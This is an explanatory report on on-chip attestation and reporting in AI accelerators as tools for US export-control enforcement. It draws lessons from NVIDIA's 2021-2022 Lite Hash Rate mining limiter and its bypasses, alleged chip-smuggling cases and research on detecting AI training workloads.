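# On-Chip Reporting in AI Accelerators and the Precedent of Cryptocurrency-Mining Detection

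## What an AI chip can report, and why governments want it

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the calculations that train and run AI models. The best known are the data-center graphics processing units (GPUs) of the US company NVIDIA, such as the H100 and the H200. These chips have sensors and counters that track temperature, power draw and load. Recent ones also hold a secret cryptographic key that they can use to prove their identity to a remote computer. In on-chip reporting, the chip measures something about itself, and software sends the result, signed with the key, to another party.

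Data-center operators rely on such measurements to keep their machines running properly. Policy researchers and some US lawmakers also want to use them to let a government check where an exported chip is or what it is computing. NVIDIA set a partial precedent in 2021 and 2022, when it sold gaming cards with Lite Hash Rate (LHR), a limiter that detected mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and slowed it down.

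### The layers of an accelerator system

How much anyone can trust a report depends on which part of the machine produced it. The lowest layer is the silicon, whose circuits include the sensors, counters for events such as memory reads, and a small protected area for the secret key. Everything the chip computes passes through these circuits, but they yield only raw counts and voltages, which don't identify the program or the customer. The silicon also has no internet connection of its own, so a data-center GPU has to send any message to the outside world over its links to its host computer and neighboring GPUs.

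Firmware is the low-level software, stored on the device, that starts and controls the chip. It reads the sensors, sets the clock speed, and requests signatures from the protected area. The manufacturer signs the firmware and can build the chip to reject any version it has not signed. Firmware is therefore a suitable place for functions the manufacturer does not want the owner to change.

The driver runs on the host computer, and the operating system and other programs use the chip through it. Information at this level is much easier to interpret, and includes which program is submitting work, how much memory it takes, and which routines it launches. But the host belongs to the owner, who can often keep an old driver or modify a new one. Ordinary host software runs above the driver and includes monitoring programs that gather telemetry (measurements a device makes of itself and sends elsewhere).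 This is usually the first layer with a normal network connection. It can add information that isn't on the chip, such as the machine's network address or the name of the job, but the owner can uninstall it.

The last layer is a remote server, which may belong to the owner, the manufacturer or an auditor. It receives whatever the host passes on, and it can record when each message arrived and from which address. Measurements taken at the lower layers are hard for the owner to falsify, but they reveal little about whose work the chip is doing, and the more informative data comes from layers the owner controls.

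### Detecting, recording, reporting and acting

Discussions of chip governance tend to conflate four functions. Detecting means inferring from measurements that an activity is under way, as LHR did with Ethereum mining. Recording means keeping a result until someone reads it. For instance, a counter that can only go up could hold the total number of calculations a chip has performed. Reporting means delivering a result to another party, as when a developer's chips send a regulator a signed total of the computation used to train a model. Acting means throttling or disabling the chip. The clearest proposed example is offline licensing, which *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes as a cryptographic lock that lets a chip operate only while it has a license.

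| Function | Does it need the owner's cooperation? | Does it need a network? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detecting | No, if it runs in silicon or firmware; yes, if it runs in a driver the owner can replace | No |
| Recording | Not to write the record; usually yes to read it | No |
| Reporting | Yes, since the message leaves through the owner's host and network | Yes, unless an inspector reads the chip on site |
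| Acting by a rule stored on the chip | No, if the rule is in silicon or firmware | No |
| Acting on a remote command | Yes, in that the owner can cut the connection | Yes |

LHR detected mining and acted on it within the card, without needing to send NVIDIA a message. A location report, by contrast, informs someone but leaves the chip running. Reporting and enforcement are easily merged. O'Gara and colleagues, for example, suggest that reliable location reports could reveal where smuggled chips have ended up and allow someone to deactivate them there, but deactivation would need a second mechanism with its own risks. Elsewhere they do distinguish mechanisms that give outsiders visibility from those that enforce a rule. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) goes further and puts classifying workloads, verifying a chip's location and enforcing limits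 on its use under three separate headings. It also warns that hardware monitoring meant for the largest AI developers could be used to surveil individuals who use the same hardware legitimately.

Of the four functions, reporting is the easiest for an owner to stop. An owner without the key cannot forge a signed message, but can stop messages from being sent by unplugging a cable. A reporting scheme therefore needs a rule, set outside the chip, for how to treat missing reports. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes such a rule for a method that uses no electronics. The government would ask an owner to send in a particular chip within a day or two, and would investigate if it did not arrive. Under offline licensing, by contrast, a chip stops working if its owner does not obtain a new license, which makes licensing a much stronger instrument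 than reporting and a more contentious one.

### How a chip proves its identity

Attestation is a signed statement by which a chip proves its identity and the state of its firmware or configuration to a remote party. It rests on the device key, a secret unique to one chip. The key comes as a mathematically linked pair. The private half, *sk*, stays inside the silicon, and anyone may know the public half, *pk*. The manufacturer keeps a record of *pk* and issues a certificate, itself signed, which vouches that *pk* belongs to a genuine chip of a given model. In outline, a check then runs like this:

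1. The verifier picks a random number *n* that it has never used before and sends it to the chip. This is the challenge.
2. The chip assembles its measurements *m*. These are cryptographic hashes of its firmware and settings, that is, short fingerprints that change if even one bit of the original changes.
3. The chip computes a signature *s* = Sign(*sk*, *n* ‖ *m*), where ‖ means that the two pieces stand end to end, and returns *m*, *s* and its certificate.
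4. The verifier confirms that the manufacturer issued the certificate and has not withdrawn it, that *s* is valid under *pk* for exactly this *n* and *m*, and that *m* matches the manufacturer's published values for approved firmware.

The random number shows that the chip's reply is new. Without it, someone could save one good reply and replay it for years, long after the chip had a new owner or different firmware.

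This technology already exists and has commercial uses. In confidential computing, where hardware is meant to prevent even the machine's operator from reading or altering code and data, a cloud customer can demand an attestation before sending anything sensitive to a rented GPU. It is less clear how ready the installed chips are for export enforcement. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told the AI policy outlet Transformer that NVIDIA's documentation shows the necessary key is already embedded in its processors (*Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*). Avellar and Grunewald also treat the key as a built-in feature of advanced chips, yet their implementation steps include providing each chip with a unique secret key. They may mean older chips or chips from other makers, but they do not explain.

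A reply that passes every check shows that something holding this chip's private key has just answered, and that the measured firmware is an approved version. Both conclusions assume that nobody has extracted the key and that the code taking the measurements is sound. O'Gara and colleagues consider protecting chips from physical tampering an open research problem when the attacker may be a state.

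The reply contains nothing about location. An H100 would return an equally valid signature in Texas or Shenzhen. To learn anything about the chip's location, the verifier needs another measurement, such as how long the reply took to arrive. Attestation also does not establish that the chip is being used honestly, because approved firmware will run a weapons simulation as well as a weather forecast. A chip could also sign measurements of its activity. The signature would show that the measurements came from that chip unaltered, but someone would still have to work out what the activity was.

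### What the export rules depend on

The strongest demand for such reports comes from US export controls, which forbid shipping certain goods to certain places or buyers without a government license. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, administers these controls. The US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, citing national security.

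The rules have since loosened in some respects and tightened in others. In January 2026, BIS began to consider licenses case by case for sales to China of chips up to the performance of the H200, according to Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that exporters already needed a license to ship advanced chips to about 40 other countries. They also needed one to ship to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips were going to another country. BIS restated this requirement in May in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

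A further rule, in force since November 19, 2026, added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list of countries. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* reports that the Commerce Department considers these five a higher risk for diversion, the transfer of an exported chip to an unauthorized place, user or use. The rule also covers data centers anywhere in the world that provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power over a network. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if the data center's customers change.

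A license can therefore depend on the country where a chip is located, the company that owns it, or the company that rents it remotely. A chip's own report can help establish the country but is much less useful for identifying the owner or renter. Of the ten verification methods that Avellar and Grunewald survey, only delay-based location verification depends on the chip's signed replies. The methods for checking users and uses rely on corporate records and audits, and better attestation would not obviously change that.

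### Why BIS has trouble following the chips

BIS is small for the job. Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as limited and its technology as outdated, and they doubt that the $450 million the Trump administration has requested for fiscal year 2027 would be enough. On-site inspection, the most familiar way to check on exported goods, takes staff time at every visit.

Resale makes the task harder. NVIDIA sells some chips directly to the companies that will use them and others through server builders such as Dell and Super Micro. Still others go through a few large distributors to many small resellers. Once a reseller has passed the chips on, NVIDIA and the server builders are not liable for a diversion unless they had "knowledge" of it, a legal standard that includes a duty to look into warning signs. Foreign resellers are also liable under US law, but following their records may be impractical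 without help from their governments. Grunewald told Transformer that a shell company or distributor in a third country such as Malaysia usually imports the chips legally, then someone relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears.

Nobody knows how many chips have taken that route. In 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, looked at the possible routes and the state of enforcement and forecast that smugglers could move thousands to tens of thousands of AI chips a year into China if they tried (CNAS 2023). Two years later Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips had gone in during 2024, according to CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025). The largest estimate comes from Isabel Juniewicz of the research group Epoch AI. Her April 2026 report, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics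 of AI*, gives a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. These figures are not directly comparable to the earlier ones because they cover several years and measure computing power, in units of one H100 chip, instead of counting chips. At the median, smuggled chips would make up roughly a third of all the computing power in China.

These estimates are not independent. Juniewicz's resale figure draws in part on earlier work by Grunewald and Fist, and Grunewald also co-wrote the survey of verification methods, so a good deal of the public case rests on a few people's reading of the same scattered reports. Trade records provide some evidence of a different kind. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, a gap that Epoch AI considers consistent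 with smuggling.

NVIDIA disputes the scale of chip diversion. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, once said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". By October 2026 the company had softened its position, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista* (2026), and was describing the diversion that authorities and journalists had uncovered as insignificant compared with the capacity China already has. That is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's tally of publicly alleged cases, which comes to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, or a quarter of the computing power that China is thought to have imported legally or produced at home. However, courts have not tested most of those allegations, and Epoch treats the total as neither an upper nor a lower bound.

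### The Super Micro indictment

One of the alleged cases bears directly on what a chip's own report could add. Fortune (2026) reported that on March 19, 2026, federal agents arrested Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server builder Super Micro, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. Prosecutors charged both men and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the company's Taiwan office, with conspiring to divert servers containing restricted NVIDIA chips to China.

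The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia posed as the end user and bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, and that the conspirators sent large numbers of them on to China in unmarked boxes. The defendants allegedly filled storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas to satisfy Super Micro's own compliance staff. Super Micro audited a warehouse stocked with these dummies in August 2025. Some of the same dummies, with transferred labels and serial-number stickers, were allegedly in place for a later inspection by the Commerce Department.

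Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026), and Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case. Sun's plea does not prove the charges against either of them. Super Micro is not a defendant.

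If the account is right, the inspections had two weaknesses. A serial number on a sticker does not prove that the equipment is genuine, and counting boxes in a storeroom does not show whether they contain working equipment. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should test whether equipment works. They suggest checking serial numbers first, then obtaining a cryptographic attestation from a chip that is switched on. A replica could not sign the attestation because it has no device key.

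That test would still have been difficult to run in the warehouse. Genuine servers in storage are switched off and disconnected, so they respond no more than dummies do until an inspector selects some, has them powered up and connects to them. Remote checks have the same limitation, because a chip cannot respond to a challenge over a network until someone installs it. Avellar and Grunewald concede that a diversion in transit would go undetected.

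## NVIDIA's cryptocurrency-mining limiter, 2021–2022

NVIDIA was worried about who was buying its chips before the US government was. In early 2021, Ethereum miners were buying so many of its GeForce gaming cards that gamers struggled to get one. In response, NVIDIA introduced a limiter that cut mining speed on new cards roughly in half. A few months later, the company named it Lite Hash Rate (LHR). Hash rate is the number of mining calculations a device performs each second. Within about fifteen months of the limiter's introduction, miners had regained full speed.

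NVIDIA's limiter depended on what a chip was doing, whereas export rules mostly depend on where a chip is and who owns or rents it. A chip's activity is harder to establish from outside, and the limiter also had to work on hardware owned by people who wanted it to fail.

### Why miners wanted gaming cards

Until September 2022 Ethereum ran on proof of work, a scheme in which computers race to solve a numerical puzzle. The winner adds the next block of transactions to the shared ledger and collects new coins. The only way to solve the puzzle is to guess, and Xing (2025), in *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, sets out what one guess involves:

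1. The miner's card combines a summary of the proposed block with a trial number, called a nonce, and scrambles the two with a cryptographic hash function.
2. The result points to a place in a table of about 4 gigabytes, which the card keeps in its memory. The card reads the data stored there.
3. It mixes that data into the result, and the new result points to another place in the table. The card repeats this 64 times.
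4. It condenses the outcome into a 32-byte number. If the number falls at or below the network's threshold, the nonce is a solution. Otherwise the card tries the next one.

Almost all the time goes on reading the table. Each read fetches 128 bytes, so a guess takes 64 × 128 = 8,192 bytes of reading, and this puts a ceiling on the speed of any card:

hash rate ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ 8,192 bytes

Xing's test card, the NVIDIA CMP 170HX mining processor, can read 1,493 gigabytes a second from memory. The formula gives it a ceiling of 182 million guesses a second (MH/s), and its listed hash rate is 164 MH/s, or 90 percent of that. Because the card already runs so close to the limit set by its memory, a faster arithmetic unit would hardly help. Miners needed fast memory, and gaming cards have a lot of it.

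Ethereum miners also had money to spend. Their revenue reached a record in April 2021, according to The Block's *Nvidia weakens potential hash rate from GeForce chips to discourage miners* (2021).

On February 18, 2021, NVIDIA announced the limiter together with a line of Cryptocurrency Mining Processors (CMPs), cards with no display outputs that it sold only for mining. In the company's announcement, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*, Wuebbling (2021) said that CMPs did not meet the specifications for a GeForce card, so making them would not take cards away from gamers. Leaving out the display outputs improved airflow and let miners pack the cards more tightly.

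On their merits the new cards were a poor buy. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware* compared NVIDIA's figures for them with figures for gaming cards from Minerstat, a service for miners:

| Card | Type | Hash rate (MH/s) | Power (watts) | MH/s per watt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 3080 | Gaming | 98 | 224 | 0.44 |
| CMP 90HX | Mining | 86 | 320 | 0.27 |
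| RTX 3060 Ti | Gaming | 60 | 120 | 0.50 |
| CMP 50HX | Mining | 45 | 250 | 0.18 |
| CMP 30HX | Mining | 26 | 125 | 0.21 |

The comparison may favor the gaming cards, since miners usually tune theirs to save power. Even so, AnandTech estimated that the 90HX made financial sense only at around $600. Xing collected third-party estimates that put its average 2021 price at $1,400 to $1,700.

The limiter changed that calculation, because an RTX 3080 at half speed manages about 49 MH/s, which makes the 90HX nearly twice as fast. So the limiter protected gamers, as NVIDIA said, but it also created a market for a product that miners would otherwise have had little reason to buy. According to Xing, NVIDIA's revenue from CMPs in the four quarters of its fiscal year 2022 was $155 million, $266 million, $105 million and $24 million. Sales had therefore collapsed well before Ethereum mining ended. It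 is hard to say how much the limiter contributed to either the rise or the fall, because coin prices and the supply of gaming cards were also changing.

### What NVIDIA disclosed about the mechanism

The first limited card was the GeForce RTX 3060, which went on sale on February 25, 2021. Wuebbling wrote that NVIDIA had designed the card's drivers to detect "specific attributes" of the Ethereum mining algorithm and limit the hash rate by around 50 percent. Testers reported a drop from about 40–45 MH/s to about 20–25 MH/s, which is consistent with that limit. The card's memory bandwidth is 360 gigabytes a second, which gives a ceiling of 44 MH/s by the formula above, so the unrestricted card mined about as fast as its memory allowed.

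NVIDIA did not name the attributes in its announcement, but some can be guessed from the algorithm. Mining keeps the memory close to its limit for hours, scatters its reads across a table of known size, and does little arithmetic in between. Few games use the hardware this way. The driver also handles every program before it reaches the chip, so it could have recognized the mining code itself. NVIDIA did not say whether the driver examined the code, the memory traffic or both, or how the card slowed down once the driver detected mining. When the company extended the limiter to more cards in May 2021, HEXUS noted that the announcement did not discuss the technology.

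NVIDIA disclosed more about what protected the limiter. Owners can usually replace a driver, so a limiter only in the driver would have been easy to remove. The company first told reporters that nobody could hack the software to remove the limiter. It then said in a longer statement, printed in PC Gamer's *Nvidia says its cryptocurrency mining limiter 'cannot be hacked'*, that a "secure handshake" between the driver, the RTX 3060 silicon and the card's firmware prevented users from removing it. Brian Del Rizzo, an NVIDIA spokesperson, repeated this on Twitter the day after the launch announcement.

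The statement identifies the three parties to the handshake but not what passes between them. The chip and its firmware probably withhold full performance unless they recognize an approved driver. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia* (2021) notes that NVIDIA had encrypted the firmware on its graphics cards for several years, so an outsider could not easily read it, change it and load it back. The reporter inferred that miners would need a matching driver and either firmware written from scratch or a leaked version without the limit. He expected someone to manage this eventually, but too late to matter, since mining was getting steadily harder. He also pointed out that the limiter covered only Ethereum, so other coins might still pay well enough to attract miners without any tampering.

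For people who bought the cards to play games or edit video, it mattered more whether the limiter ever slowed anything other than mining. In its announcements, NVIDIA described the limit as specific to Ethereum but gave no error rate. A detector for one algorithm can be narrow, which should keep false alarms low.

### Whether a report left the computer

NVIDIA's public statements about the limiter do not describe any report to the company. Wuebbling's February post describes the driver detecting mining and the hash rate dropping. All three parts of the handshake are inside the owner's machine. Wuebbling's second post, *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, covers which cards would carry the limit and how retailers would label them, and it also mentions no message to anyone.

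NVIDIA did not deny sending reports of detected mining either. The driver ran on a host computer that was normally connected to the internet, so it could have sent them. But the limiter did not need reporting to serve its purpose, because NVIDIA could make the cards unattractive to miners without knowing who the miners were or how many there were. On the available evidence, LHR detected mining and acted on it, but it is unknown whether it recorded anything.

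### From launch to removal

The limiter first failed in March 2021, about three weeks after the RTX 3060 went on sale, when NVIDIA released a beta driver, version 470.05, that lacked the limit on some setups. Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* quotes an NVIDIA spokesperson's statement to The Verge that a driver for developers had "inadvertently included code used for internal development". The handshake did not prevent this, presumably because the driver was a genuine NVIDIA product and the card accepted it.

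Withdrawing the driver did not remove the copies people had already downloaded, so NVIDIA changed the hardware it was shipping. RTX 3060 cards that left the factory from mid-May 2021 required a new driver, version 466.24 according to HotHardware's *Gigabyte GeForce RTX 3060 Lite Hash Rate Cards Bring Relief* and 466.27 according to Laptop Mag. Gigabyte, which builds cards around NVIDIA's chips, listed its new cards as revision 2.0.

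In late May NVIDIA extended the limit to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards, models that had gone on sale in late 2020 without it. According to AnandTech's *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, the new cards' firmware required a minimum driver version, so they could not run on the older drivers, which had no throttle. The extension did not include the top model, the RTX 3090. Because the same models now existed in limited and unlimited forms, NVIDIA had its partners label the limited cards "Lite Hash Rate" or "LHR" on boxes and in shop listings.

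Wuebbling said the change would not affect cards people had already bought. That was fair to those customers, who had paid for cards that mined at full speed, but it meant that every RTX 3080 already in a mining farm stayed unlimited and owners of the first RTX 3060s could keep using the faulty driver.

In August 2021, less than three months after the revised cards were released, a third-party mining program raised their hash rate to about 70 percent of the full rate. An RTX 3080 went from about 49 MH/s to about 69, so the limiter now reduced its mining speed by about 30 percent instead of half. The reduction stayed at roughly that level into 2022.

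In late February 2022, a hacker group called LAPSUS$ claimed to have stolen a terabyte of NVIDIA's internal data. Cryptonewz (2022) reported on March 1 that the group demanded an update removing the limiter from every RTX 30-series card and was also offering to sell its own software for bypassing it. The demand was public, but the software may not have worked as advertised, since the group had an obvious interest in exaggerating. Mining programs that restored full speed on LHR cards became available in May 2022.

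The limiter lost its purpose on September 15, 2022, when Ethereum switched to proof of stake, under which participants secure the network by depositing coins instead of racing to compute. Ethereum mining on GPUs ended that day, and in October NVIDIA released a driver that removed the limit. The CMPs, NVIDIA's mining-only cards, had no display outputs, and NVIDIA had reduced their general computing performance, so neither gamers nor most other users had much use for them. Xing estimates that owners threw out or resold hundreds of thousands of these cards.

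The limiter met its technical target on the RTX 3060 for three weeks. On later cards, it cut the hash rate by the full 50 percent for under three months and by a smaller amount for about nine more. Hash rates don't measure whether the limiter achieved NVIDIA's stated aim of getting more cards to gamers at better prices. It may have deterred some miners even though a bypass came later, because a miner deciding what to buy in June 2021 had to consider that the cards might stay slow.

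### What AI governance writers take from it

James Petrie, the compute security expert whom Transformer quoted on device keys, makes the clearest use of the limiter in writing on AI chips. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), he designs a version of offline licensing that a manufacturer could deliver as a firmware update. Each license would allow one particular chip a set number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace its circuits, and the chip would halt when they ran out. He thinks this is probably simpler to build than NVIDIA's mining restrictions, because the chip would not have to distinguish one kind of work from another. He roughly estimates that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six.

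Petrie was comparing engineering effort, and he is surely right that counting ticks is easier than recognizing a program. But *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) cites him, without his caveats, for the claim that firmware licensing could be in place within a year, and rates it as easy. The limiter's history is a reason to be cautious about that rating. The limiter first failed because NVIDIA shipped a driver that left it out, not because it couldn't recognize mining, and NVIDIA could similarly ship firmware without a working license check.

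Petrie considers this kind of failure. He warns that if the manufacturer signs and releases one flawed version, the flaw remains exploitable indefinitely on chips that have not moved past that version. His remedy is rollback protection, which uses a counter in the chip that can only increase to block older firmware. He would also have owners prove by attestation that they had advanced the counter. NVIDIA's minimum driver version in May 2021 was a partial form of the same idea, but it came after the mistake and applied only to new cards. Petrie also lists the dangers of someone stealing the manufacturer's signing key or an employee releasing altered firmware. Whether or not it yielded such a key, the LAPSUS$ break-in showed that the manufacturer's own network must also be secure.

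TechPowerUp drew a looser comparison when NVIDIA prepared a version of its RTX 4090 gaming card that would comply with US export controls. It called the card somewhat similar in concept to LHR, while noting that government policy had played no part in LHR. In both cases, NVIDIA sold a deliberately weakened card to keep one group of buyers from getting the strong one. However, the export version had a lower maximum performance for everyone who bought it, whatever they ran. It did not try to detect particular programs, so it could not misidentify them, but it also slowed buyers whom nobody had reason to worry about, which LHR was meant to avoid.

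### One algorithm against many

Mining was close to the easiest case for a detector. NVIDIA had to recognize one published algorithm, which every Ethereum miner ran and which stayed essentially the same for as long as the limiter existed. Miners also had very little freedom to disguise the work, because the network accepted only correct answers to its puzzle, and a miner who changed the calculation would have earned nothing.

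No such network dictates an AI developer's computations. The developer chooses the model's design, the number formats, the batch sizes and how to divide the work among chips, and may change all of them next month for ordinary business reasons. The demands on a chip vary even when it runs a single model. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani et al., 2026) reports simulations in which shrinking the chip's on-board cache severely slowed the reading of a prompt but barely affected the writing of the answer, while slower access to that cache did the reverse.

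A regulator would also be looking for something less definite than Ethereum mining, which is defined by the program alone. Whether a chip is training a model above the permitted size or working for a Chinese parent company depends partly on the program and partly on the work's scale, purpose or customer, and no counter on the chip records purpose or customer. A regulator could settle for detecting a broader category, such as large-scale training of any kind, but would then have to separate the permitted cases from the forbidden ones by other means.

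If NVIDIA could not keep its limiter working on the easiest possible detection problem, one should not expect better results on a harder one. But licensing schemes like Petrie's and location checks do not need to detect workloads at all, so the precedent is weaker evidence against them than against workload classification. For them, the limiter is relevant because it shows how long a restriction lasts on hardware that someone else owns.

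### Owners who want the restriction gone

Miners had a reason to bypass the limiter: for someone with a thousand limited RTX 3080s, a full bypass added as much speed as buying a thousand more of the same cards. Anyone who wrote a working bypass could pass it on to every other miner at almost no cost, and the bypasses of 2021 and 2022 spread as ordinary software downloads. Petrie holds that a chip restriction must above all withstand attacks that scale in this way. He is less worried about attacks that require delicate work on each chip, since few actors could carry them out reliably on thousands of chips.

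A smuggler of AI chips would have at least as much to gain from defeating a limiter as a miner did. LHR left a miner with half a card's speed, but a chip that refuses to run without a license is nearly worthless to its holder until somebody defeats the check. The holder might also be a state, with better laboratories and more patience than any mining farm. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) argues that on-chip mechanisms are useful only if they keep working while someone is actively trying to get around them, and that the commercial versions of these technologies are not usually built to withstand a well-funded attacker who has the hardware in hand. O'Gara and colleagues call for more research on how people could circumvent throttling on current chips.

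There are some reasons to think that AI chips could do better. I think the most important is that NVIDIA lacked an incentive to make its mining limiter work well.

NVIDIA earned money on a card whether a gamer or a miner bought it, and a bypass did the company little harm beyond embarrassment. A manufacturer whose export license depended on the mechanism would have more reason to test it properly and repair it quickly. CNAS proposes to create that incentive by promising chip companies better access to export markets in return for specified security features. It also wants the government to run attack exercises and offer a public prize for finding weaknesses in today's AI chips. NVIDIA would probably not welcome this arrangement, since it now maintains that hard-coded controls of this kind are always a bad idea.

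Owners of AI chips also face different risks from those miners faced. Mining was legal, and miners who bypassed the limiter risked little more than an unstable computer. A cloud company in Malaysia or Brazil that tampered with its AI chips could lose its supply of new ones. That threat would do less to deter a buyer in China who already relies on smugglers.

Supporters of on-chip controls also tend not to demand perfection. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) favors firmware that lets chips lock themselves after tampering or a move to an unauthorized area. It presents such features as a supplement to export controls and concedes that they would not be perfectly secure. By that standard LHR looks somewhat better, since a year of reduced speed costs a miner income. But a software bypass also works on chips that have already been sold. The programs of May 2022 restored full speed to LHR cards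 that people had bought a year earlier, including any they had stockpiled. A buyer of restricted AI chips who expects a bypass could stockpile them for the same reason.

### A throttle in the card and a report to a regulator

LHR gives no direct evidence about reporting, which would be easier in some ways and harder in others. A throttle that mistakes a weather simulation for mining immediately slows the simulation and angers a paying customer. A mistaken report leaves the work running, and an official can ask questions before taking any action against the owner. A regulator with enough staff to follow up on reports could therefore tolerate more detection errors than would be acceptable in a throttle.

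NVIDIA's limiter only had to slow the card down, so it did not depend on anyone trusting a report. A report is useful to a regulator only if the regulator can trust that the chip measured the right thing and that the owner did not alter the result. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) finds that even the H100 has no built-in way to keep a sealed log of its use. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a RAND analysis that the H100 already counts calculations, memory accesses and traffic between chips, and that a manufacturer could adapt those counters for governance. The same paper also cites an assessment that on-chip mechanisms are technologically immature and have no working prototypes.

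A failure of on-chip reporting would also be harder to notice than a failure of the limiter. Anyone with an LHR card could run a mining program and read the hash rate off the screen, so the public knew within days when the limiter had stopped working. The people who defeated it advertised the fact because they wanted users or customers, and NVIDIA could then respond, as it did in May 2021. A company or government that had learned to make a restricted chip send false reports would have good reason to keep that secret, and the regulator would continue to receive reports that looked normal.

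## Identifying a workload from a chip's own measurements

NVIDIA's Lite Hash Rate limiter restricted mining by the card's own owner. Other mining detectors protect owners from intruders who mine at the owner's expense. Detecting AI training on behalf of a government is closer to the limiter's situation, but the detectors that protect owners show what chip measurements can do when nobody is tampering with them.

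### Mining detectors that serve the owner

Intel Threat Detection Technology (TDT) is a set of security functions for Intel processors. Microsoft uses it in Defender for Endpoint, its security software for organizations, to find mining malware. Microsoft describes the path from chip to alert roughly like this:

1. Counters in the processor's performance monitoring unit record low-level events as programs run.
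2. Mining repeats the same mathematical operations over and over. When this activity passes a threshold, the unit triggers a signal.
3. A machine-learning model checks the signal for the footprint of coin mining.
4. Defender blocks the program, notifies the user through Windows Security, and raises an alert in the organization's security console.

Microsoft claims that this detection method works even if the malware scrambles its code or hides in a virtual machine, because the counters record what the processor does and not what the program looks like. The alert goes to the user and the organization's security staff. An organization that uses Defender does not have to install anything further because, according to Intel, the function is "agentless" and built into Windows. Microsoft also receives some telemetry, which it uses to improve its models. The counters are in the computer's main processor,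 so TDT does not monitor AI accelerators.

NVIDIA's Morpheus, a toolkit for building security software, includes an example detector that reads the logs of nvidia-smi, a standard tool for checking a GPU's state. NVIDIA's *Morpheus Models* describes a classifier that sorts GPU activity into anomalous work, such as mining or malware, and normal work, such as training AI models. The stated goal is to detect mining and take corrective action. NVIDIA's *Anomalous Behavior Profiling with Forest Inference Library (FIL) Example* warns that mining can be difficult to detect because it looks similar to other valid workloads.

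The data center's operator decides whether to use NVIDIA's mining detection. According to the manual for UFM Cyber-AI, NVIDIA's monitoring product for data-center networks, the operator must install Morpheus, switch it on in a configuration file, separately enable the collection of GPU counters, and copy in a trained model (NVIDIA, 2025). The software then writes any mining events to output files, so the alert reaches whoever at the data center reads them. The model's file name contains the words "crypto" and "resnet", which suggests that NVIDIA trained it to tell mining from ResNet, a common image-recognition network. That would be a much narrower task than picking out mining among everything a data center runs.

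### What makes training recognizable

A government would more likely want to find AI training than cryptocurrency mining. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators who could monitor what chips do might have less need to restrict where the chips go. They add that chip makers might want the same ability to enforce their own terms, since some customers have bought gaming cards in bulk and used them for AI training that NVIDIA's terms prohibit.

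Most of the research tries to distinguish training from inference, the use of a finished model. Inference involves only the forward pass, in which the model processes its input. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how each of the model's parameters should change, and an optimizer update, which makes those changes. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) infer in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that training uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text.

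A high power reading alone is weak evidence of training, because an inference server also draws more power when it processes more text. The balance between arithmetic and memory traffic is not conclusive either. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 non-training configurations on an H100, and 101 of them fell within the range typical of training.

Patterns over time are more useful. During training, the optimizer update mostly moves data to and from memory, so power draw dips briefly while it runs. A typical classifier divides the measurements into windows of a few seconds and calculates features of each, such as how much the power varies and whether the pattern repeats. It then applies a random forest, a set of several hundred decision trees that vote on the type of workload.

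Three further studies use measurements that the owner's software cannot alter. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) both use a current probe clamped around a GPU's power cables. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates a meter on the supply to a whole data center.

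| Study | Measurement | Hardware | Workloads | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine on-chip readings a second, including power, memory use and utilization | Nine NVIDIA GPU models, up to eight GPUs at once | 867 training runs (421 disguised), 352 inference runs, 185 others | Caught 98.9% of training; wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work |
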